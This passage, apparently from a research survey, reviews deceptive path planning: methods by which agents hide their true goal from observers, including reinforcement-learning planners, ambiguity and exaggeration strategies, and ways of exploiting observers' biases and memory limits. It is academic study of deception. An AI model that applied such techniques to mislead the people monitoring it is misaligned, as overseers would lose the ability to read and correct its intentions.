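DEAM's learners have to train from scratch when the map changes, but the policy that Fatemi and colleagues train on small grids also works on new grids. They represent the surroundings as a graph of places and connections. A graph neural network combines each place's information with its neighbours', using the same calculation at every place, so it can process graphs of different sizes.

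The reward is designed to keep the agent from gaining by getting lost. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for exceeding a time limit, and earns a bonus for deception only the first time it enters a place. If it doesn't reach the goal in time, the training program cancels all its deception bonuses.

For exaggeration, the bonus is simulation, calculated with Savas and colleagues' observer model. For ambiguity, the corresponding measure made training difficult, so they used distances. With one decoy, the bonus is

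1 − | distance to D − distance to T | / distance between D and T.

On the grid, the distance bonus is 1 in column 0, 0.75 one column away and 0.5 two columns away. The original ambiguity cost rises from 0 to 1.52 in the first column and then only to 1.93 in the next. The distance bonus therefore gives an agent that has strayed a few columns a much clearer signal to return.

The time limit also lets a user adjust how deceptive the agent is without retraining it. During training, the limits ranged from just enough time for a shortest route to enough for a trip through the decoy. After training, the agent went straight to its goal when it had no time to spare, and took increasingly deceptive routes when given 30, 60 or 90 extra steps. It could also respond to a new decoy partway through a trip, sometimes by following an S-shaped path towards one decoy and then the other.

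These results show what the policy can do but not how reliably, because in the tests on new grids Fatemi and colleagues chose the start and goal positions by hand to show off the deception. Fang and colleagues still list new environments, goal positions and forms of deception as challenges for learned planners, and their own method uses no training.

### Learning with a map in the reward

*Deceptive Path Planning via Count-Based Reinforcement Learning under Specific Time Constraint* (2024) uses Q-learning for trips with a deadline. The agent's state includes the moves it has made, so it can take the remaining time into account. In each cell, it receives a reward of 1 minus the probability the observer assigns to the true goal, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It receives 100 for reaching the goal and −9 for running out of time.

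On 100 random 10-by-10 maps with one decoy, the agent trained for 100,000 episodes on each problem. Its routes were on average 12.53 per cent more deceptive than those of four earlier strategies with the same time limits, although some of the earlier strategies' routes were better. Because every cell adds to the reward, the agent tends to use all the available time by lingering where the true goal looks unlikely.

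The program calculates these rewards from shortest-path costs to both goals, which it computes from a known map before training starts. The agent learns by trial and error, but its rewards require prior knowledge of the dynamics, and a planner with the same map could compute an optimal route directly. A second version handles continuous movement, but the study tested it on only four maps and compared it with a weak baseline, an agent that walked randomly until it reached the goal.

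### Learning against an opponent

Mareddy and Maity (2025) train the observer as well as the deceiver in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*. A robber heads for one of several exits from a city. At each step, a police supervisor sends one unit of reinforcements to an exit and cannot take it back. Both sides use deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate Q-values. The robber earns a large reward for reaching the right exit, but loses reward for reinforcements recently sent there and for each step, with larger penalties for later steps.

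The robber therefore needs no formula for the observer's belief. However, Mareddy and Maity wrote assumptions about inference into the supervisor's reward. The supervisor earns a reward for reinforcing the exit the robber has just approached, if there is only one. If there are several, it earns the reward for choosing the one with the lowest sum of distance and existing reinforcements. It also earns a bonus for not reinforcing an exit the robber has already visited, so it learns to rule out a decoy the robber has reached and left, which a simple cost-difference observer fails to do.

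They report that both sides settled into stable behaviour that resembled an equilibrium, including on maps with obstacles. But the supervisor learned to follow these rules, so the robber's success against it does not show that it could deceive an opponent who reasons differently. The distances in the rules also ignore obstacles, so a supervisor trained this way could misjudge a robber who has to go around a wall.

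Cao and colleagues first train their learning observer, a neural network, to recognise honest routes. It then predicts the goal of each trip from the first 40 to 60 per cent of the route, and is updated afterwards with the whole route and the true goal. The ambiguity model deceived this observer well at first but kept using similar routes, which the observer learned to recognise. DEAM also became less effective, as did an agent that adjusted its policy after every trip but was always responding to the previous version of the observer.

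Their method, Deceptive Meta Planning, adds a slower level of learning. The agent still adjusts its policy after each trip, but after every two trips the program also changes the policy these adjustments start from, so that the adjusted policy will work better against the updated observer. Over 400 trips, this agent kept the probability of its true goal lower than any other agent did, though its routes were slightly longer. When the program changed the starting policy after every trip, the advantage largely disappeared.

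Cao and colleagues prove that the method anticipates the observer's learning, but their proof relies on second-order terms, which describe how a change in the agent's policy would alter the observer's next update. They left these terms out of the program they tested to save computation. The experiments therefore support the two-level method, but not necessarily the explanation in the proof.

### Knowledge that learning does not replace

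All these methods need a list of candidate goals. DEAM also needs a reward for each one at every practice step, so someone must specify what the agent would have received if the decoy D had been its goal. This is easy when the decoy is a destination on a map, but harder when it is a purpose, as when a patrol should look like a delivery.

Most of these methods also need assumptions about the observer. Liu and colleagues describe their planners as having no explicit observer model, but the ambiguity model calculates the probabilities that an observer using the Q-difference formula would assign. Lewis and Miller argue that ambiguity works against any recognition system, because an action that makes equal progress towards two goals cannot distinguish them. That is true only if the observer measures progress as the agent does, and an observer who knows about a wall missing from the agent's map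 does not. Cao and colleagues' agent needs no formula for the observer's belief while it adapts, but it needs the observer's predictions after every trip, which a hostile observer has no reason to supply.

Finally, the agent needs somewhere to practise, and may need to practise a lot. Cao and colleagues' agent imitated about 10,000 routes from the ambiguity model before making any trips against the observer. With 2.4 million steps, a DEAM agent could have tried each of the eight moves in every cell about 125 times on the 49-by-49 maps and 30 times on the 100-by-100 maps, ignoring the steps needed to reach each cell. A move from a given cell always has the same result on these maps, so trying each one once would have been enough to build an exact model, and value iteration could then have computed accurate Q-functions from it. Learning without a model makes more sense when there are too many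 states and actions to try, as in continuous movement.

The agent usually practises in a simulator, which already contains the dynamics even if the agent never represents them. It could practise in the real environment, but only out of the observer's sight, because thousands of trips ending at T would reveal the goal.

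## Observers who differ from the planner's model

A policy that is optimal against a modelled observer is optimal in practice only if the real observer reasons as the model does, which Liu and colleagues call unlikely. A real observer may expect deception, forget what it saw, act before the agent arrives, or remember the agent's previous trip.

### Observers who expect a trick

Liu and colleagues tested their agents on 69 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They told the participants that the agent might try to hide its destination. An honest agent, the ambiguity model and two versions of the irrationality model each produced a route on each of 40 maps. Pictures showed each route up to 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its length, which gave 480 pictures. Each participant saw 38 randomly chosen pictures and estimated how likely each destination was.

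After a quarter of the route, the participants' accuracy was close to chance. Overall, they were less accurate than the naive recognition program, even on honest routes, because the program can calculate the shortest routes exactly. After 75 per cent of the route, the program on average ranked the true goal above the decoys for every deceptive agent, while people still favoured a decoy. The agents hid their goals better among five candidates than among three. With three candidates, people at the last checkpoint did slightly better against the ambiguity model than against the honest agent. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference of less than 3 per cent to noise.

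Early in the trip, people also suspected honest agents and rated a wrong destination above the true one. Liu and colleagues think the participants assumed the agent was feinting and so discounted the goal it seemed to be approaching.

The grid shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer has α = 1 and thinks that, with probability q, the agent is moving as if it had the other goal. The observer then gives T a probability of 0.88 − 0.76q after a step to the right and 0.12 + 0.76q after a step to the left. With q = 0.6, these are 0.42 and 0.58, so an honest step to the right makes the true goal, T, look less likely than the other goal, while a feint to the left makes it look more likely. A step up leaves the probability at 0.5 for any q.

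The study does not show how much the warning mattered, because every participant received it. Judging a quarter of a route may simply be hard. Chen and colleagues compared informed and uninformed participants and found no consistent difference. Liu and colleagues' participants also had little reason to think carefully, because they earned a flat 4 dollars. They spent about 18 seconds on each picture.

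### A recogniser that loses confidence

An observer who has not been warned may still notice that an agent is behaving oddly. Masters and Sardina designed their recogniser for behaviour that is wasteful whichever goal the agent has. Their example is a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. None of these dishes needs an oven, so an observer who sees the cook heating one can call it irrational without knowing which dish the cook is making.

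Ramírez and Geffner's formula handles such behaviour badly. On the grid, one step to the right gives T a probability of 0.81. If the agent steps right, goes back and steps right again, the probability rises to 0.87, so the two wasted steps make the observer more certain. Masters and Sardina prove that this happens whenever the waste adds the same cost to every goal and one goal is already the most probable.

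Their own formula first measures how well the behaviour fits the goal it fits best:

rationality = max [ c(start, G) / c(start, G through the observed places) ].

It then uses this measure to set the observer's confidence, β:

P(G | O) ∝ P(G) exp(−β × cost difference), with β = rationality^γ.

While the agent is on a shortest route to at least one goal, β is 1. It shrinks as the route becomes wasteful for every goal, and the constant γ controls how quickly. In one example with three goals and γ = 2, an agent walked directly towards a goal and then kept looping back to the same point. The probability of that goal fell from 0.98 to 0.58 after one loop and to 0.34 by the tenth visit to that point.

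This observer does not see through a detour on the grid. An agent that goes two columns left and climbs to row 6 is on a shortest route to D the whole time, so the observer stays fully confident. Its confidence falls only when the agent turns right:

| Cell | Rationality | Naive observer's probability of T | This recogniser's probability of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2,6) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (−1,6) | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
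| (0,6) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1,6) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| (2,6) | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

After the detour, the cautious observer takes longer than the naive one to settle on T. But Masters and Sardina prove that the two observers always rank the goals in the same order, so the last deceptive point is the same for both.

Masters and Sardina suggest that a fall in the recogniser's confidence could be a sign of deception. An observer that raised an alarm when rationality fell below 0.9 would do so at (−1,6), when the agent is still 5 steps from T. An agent that climbs column 0 and then turns right would never set off the alarm, because it is always on a shortest route to T.

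This observer's belief depends on how many steps the agent has taken as well as on its cell. A planner can allow for this by including the step count in each state, as it does for a strict deadline. The linear program then works as before, but with more states.

### Observers with human limits

In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) set out to predict what a fallible person would believe about an agent's goal. Their observer is subject to confirmation bias, selective attention and memory decay.

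To model confirmation bias, they use the observer's belief after each observation as the prior for the next:

new P(G) ∝ old P(G) × exp(−β × cost difference).

Here β is 1 if the latest move fits the goal the observer already favoured, and smaller otherwise. On the grid, a step away from the favoured goal gives β = exp(−2), about 0.14, so the observer gives much less weight to evidence against its belief than to evidence for it.

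The cost difference covers the whole remembered route, so this rule counts the early moves again at every step. A correct update would use only the evidence from the latest move and would reach the same final belief as a single calculation over the whole route. Masters and colleagues accept that the reasoning may be wrong but think people reason this way. They cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people committed to a goal too early and kept believing in it after the evidence no longer supported it.

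Against such an observer, an early feint has a lasting effect. Suppose β stays at 1 and the agent goes one column left, climbs to row 6 and turns right. At (3,6), one step from T, the observer gives T a probability of only 0.12. With a two-column detour, the observer believes the goal is D even when the agent is standing on T. If β varies as in the model, a one-column detour is enough to produce this effect. The radius of maximum probability, which is 4 on the grid, no longer limits the deception. Masters and colleagues got the same result on Ramírez and Geffner's 11-by-11 grid, where another goal remained more probable than the true goal after the agent had reached the true goal.

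Selective attention matters when several things happen at once and the observer can remember only one. The model scores each event by multiplying how noticeable it is by its relevance, meaning how well it fits a plausible plan, and the observer remembers the event with the highest score. A deceiver can spend resources to make an event more noticeable, or it can stage one that fits a plausible plan better. In one example, the agent takes an awkward route to its goal while a second series of events suggests a direct trip to a decoy. The direct trip scores 1 for relevance at every step, and the true route scores between 0.58 and 0.80. The observer therefore remembers only the false trip and ends up 98 per cent sure that the decoy is the goal. Masters and colleagues compare this to a magic trick, in which the audience follows one story while the magician does something else.

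Memory decay can work against the deceiver. Old observations fade until the observer drops them, and it then treats the earliest one it still remembers as the start. Suppose an observer with no confirmation bias remembers only the last few cells. An agent climbing column −2 seems to approach both goals equally, so the probability of T rises back from 0.02 to 0.5. When the agent turns right at the top, the probability jumps to 0.88, although the agent is still on the decoy's side of the grid. By then the observer has forgotten the feint, which added four steps to the agent's path.

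A planner would therefore have to know how strong each weakness is. Masters and colleagues support the model with psychological research and worked examples, but did not fit it to people's guesses about moving agents. Some of its predictions are also hard to believe. A person who sees the agent stop at T would surely no longer think it was going to D.

### Observers who act on what they believe

Lewis and Miller tested their agents against a pirate that tries to reach the agent's destination first and steal its cargo. The pirate runs a naive recognition program, heads for whichever goal looks most probable, and moves as fast as the agent. On the 40 route-finding problems, with ten random starting positions each, it caught the agents at these rates:

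| Agent | Captured |
|---|---|
| DEAM | 54.0% |
| Ambiguity model, value iteration | 57.1% |
| Honest | 64.5% |
| Ambiguity model, learned values | 79.5% |

Deception reduced the capture rate by about ten percentage points at most, which was less than Lewis and Miller had expected. With 400 runs each, the three-point gap between DEAM and the model-based agent could easily be due to chance. The ambiguity model with learned values did worse than the honest agent because it wandered, so a pirate it had fooled at first still had time to overtake it.

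Lewis and Miller found two ways in which deception backfired. In some runs, the agent lowered the probability of its true goal without changing which goal the pirate considered most likely, so the pirate kept going the same way and the agent wasted steps. This happened mostly near the end of a trip, when the pirate was already confident. An agent on the grid would make this mistake by stepping back from column 2 to column 1, which lowers the probability of T only from 0.98 to 0.88.

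In other runs, the pirate did believe in the decoy, but the decoy lay on its way to the true goal. The false belief brought it closer to where the agent was going. The same thing happens if the true goal lies on the pirate's way to the decoy, as the grid shows. Suppose the pirate moves after each of the agent's moves and, if the goals are tied, picks one at random and keeps to it until the other is ahead:

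| Route to T | Steps | Pirate starts at (0,10), 8 steps from both goals | Pirate starts at (16,6), 12 steps from T and 20 from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then up | 10 | Caught | Safe |
| Up, then right | 10 | Caught half the time | Safe |
| Two columns left, up, then right | 14 | Safe | Caught |

A pirate that starts at (0,10) and believes D is the goal goes to the wrong side of the map and cannot get back in time. A pirate that starts at (16,6) has to pass T to reach D, so it gets to T two steps before the agent even though the detour fools it completely. The agent's route and the pirate's beliefs are the same in both cases, so the planner could not use any measure of belief to decide which detour to avoid. Lewis and Miller conclude that the agent needs to know where the pirate is and predict its path.

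### Aiming at the observer's decision

A planner can avoid the first mistake by scoring what the observer will do. Besides the score already described, which is the cost of the agent's real trip once the observer has chosen an obstacle, *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* offers one based on the trip the observer expects:

observer's value of belief = max Σ P(G) J(G,i).

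J(G,i) is the cost of the trip from the start to goal G with obstacle i in place, and the maximum is over the obstacles. The paper links this score to ambiguity and links the score for the real trip to exaggeration.

The two scores can favour opposite moves. With the barrier that adds 10 steps at either goal of the grid, the observer expects a trip of 15 steps from column 0 and 18.8 steps from one column to the left. The observer's value of belief therefore favours column 0, although moving left would make the observer block the wrong goal. This happens because the score penalises the agent for making the observer confident, even when the observer is wrong.

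The computation needed for either score grows in proportion to the number of possible obstacles, while that of the conservative planner, which plans for the worst case, doubles with each additional obstacle.

Planning for the observer's decision can make the agent less dependent on the observer model. With the two barriers, the observer blocks D whenever it gives T a probability below 0.5, and a detour one column to the left is enough for any α. This no longer holds when the stakes differ. If stopping the agent is again worth 10 at T and 1 at D, the observer blocks D only when the probability of T falls below 0.09. With α = 5, even a detour to column −4 leaves that probability at 0.17, and no detour works.

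The scores did best when the decision came during periods in which the observer's belief depended strongly on the agent's position and the obstacle strongly affected the trip. But on the map where such a period ran from step 19 to step 30, Savas and colleagues' ambiguity cost gave shorter trips after step 26. The observer is still naive, and a suspicious one could block T precisely because the agent had moved left.

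### Observers who learn from earlier trips

An observer that meets the agent repeatedly can learn its habits. Suppose trips to T always go straight up column 0, while trips to D use each of the 210 shortest routes equally often. Of the trips to D, 60 per cent begin with a step up, one in six begins with three, and one in 210 climbs all the way to (0,6). An observer that has learned these frequencies gives T a probability of about 0.63 after one step up, 0.86 after three and 0.995 after six, even though distance alone leaves the climb ambiguous.

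In tests by Cao and colleagues, the ambiguity model lost its effect over repeated trips. By the 400th trip, the neural network acting as observer recognised the true goal early in the routes of every agent except the researchers' own, which kept changing its routes. The other agents included a simpler adaptive one, whose routes stayed close together throughout.

Cao and colleagues also ran a pirate test using the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 trips, with 100 trials for each combination. The pirate chased whichever goal the observer rated most probable. It caught every agent more often as the observer gained experience. Their own agent had the lowest capture rate at each stage, and its rate rose most slowly.

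The experiment may overstate how well all the deceptive agents deceive. Cao and colleagues define the problem so that the true goal is the same on every trip and the observer learns it after each one. An observer that named the previous destination would be right from the second trip onwards, whatever route the agent took. Their network learned from the routes and did not fully use this shortcut. Repeated deception makes more sense when the destination changes, and the agent would then have to avoid a recognisable style for each goal.

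### Games in which the observer expects deception

Game theory replaces the fixed observer model with an observer that reasons about the agent's strategy. Rostobaya and colleagues study a game in which a defender places units of resources at two goals as the agent moves, and the agent wants as few units as possible at its true goal. They look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the defender's beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from what agents with each goal actually do.

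On the grid, suppose the defender's prior is 0.6 for D and 0.4 for T. In equilibrium, an agent bound for either goal climbs straight up column 0. The defender learns nothing from the climb, so it keeps its prior until the agent turns. As a result, an agent bound for T faces only 4 units instead of 10. An agent bound for D faces all 10, the same as if it had announced its goal.

The agent bound for D gains nothing from climbing, but the equilibrium requires it to climb. If agents bound for D went left at once, a climb would indicate that the goal was T, as it does to an observer who has learned the agent's habits. On other maps, the agent with the likelier goal has to randomise. With these priors, it stays on the other agent's route with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and otherwise turns off early. An agent that stays on the route is then equally likely to have either goal, so the defender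 has no reason to favour one.

The two-column detour does worse here. A naive defender with the same prior would place 4 units at T whether the agent took the climb or the detour. The equilibrium defender starts placing units at T as soon as the agent turns back from D, and places 6. Rostobaya and colleagues tested ambiguity and exaggeration on random 20-by-20 maps, with 200 maps for each obstacle density. Ambiguity did better than exaggeration, but both did worse than the equilibrium strategy.

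An equilibrium strategy also limits what any defender can achieve on average over both goals, however the defender reasons. On one 10-by-10 map with the same priors, the expected allocation to the true goal was 11.4 in equilibrium and 11 when a defender with naive beliefs faced the same agent. But the allocation against an agent with the less likely goal rose from 6 in equilibrium to 15 with the naive defender. An agent that already knows its goal may care more about the allocation for that goal than about the average.

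This protection requires strong assumptions. The map and prior must be known, and the game must have exactly two goals, moves with certain outcomes, and payoffs structured so that the defender can choose each unit without looking ahead. The agent must also know what the observer wants and can do.

The equilibrium strategy may also involve no deception. In Rostobaya and colleagues' examples, the agent does best from some starting positions by going directly to its goal. *Deception in Differential Games* (2024), which treats deception as a way to improve the game's outcome, identifies the initial conditions that let an attacker put the defender in a dilemma.

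*A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) models a pursuit in which the evader hides which target it wants to reach and the pursuer hides how well it can manoeuvre. A pursuer that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule largely overcame false initial beliefs. Deceiving the evader in return could help a clumsy pursuer that posed as agile, but it did not help an agile pursuer that posed as clumsy.

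### When ambiguity is safer

The grid allows a direct test of Lewis and Miller's argument that ambiguity works against any recognition system, which would make it safer than pointing to a decoy. The table gives the probability of T when the agent has climbed to row 3, either in column 0 or after moving two columns left. The observer has α = 1 unless the table gives another value:

| Observer | Straight climb | Two-column detour |
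|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Naive, α = 5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Expects a feint with probability 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Has confirmation bias | 0.50 | Below 0.0001 |
| Remembers only the last few cells | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Knows of a wall between columns −1 and 0 | 0.98 | 0.0003 |
| Has learned that trips to T always take this route | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The first five observers interpret movement differently, but they all draw the same conclusion from the climb, whereas the detour can lead to almost any belief. Lewis and Miller's argument is sound for uncertainty about how an observer interprets movement.

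The wall reverses the result. The climb works only if the two distances stay exactly balanced, so any error that affects one goal more than the other shifts the observer's belief towards one of them. The detour has a margin of several steps, so it can tolerate such errors. A prior that favours T has the same effect. If the observer initially gives T a probability of 0.8, the climb leaves it at 0.8, while moving two columns to the left lowers it to 0.07.

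Ambiguity is therefore safer when the agent and the observer agree on the map and the candidate goals, the prior does not favour the true goal, and agents with other goals would plausibly take the same route. A planner that knows how the observer reasons but is unsure of the distances has more reason to use a decoy. The observer can still guess even when the agent's route is perfectly ambiguous. The pirate that starts at (0,10) catches half of the agents that climb column 0, but none of those that first go two columns left.
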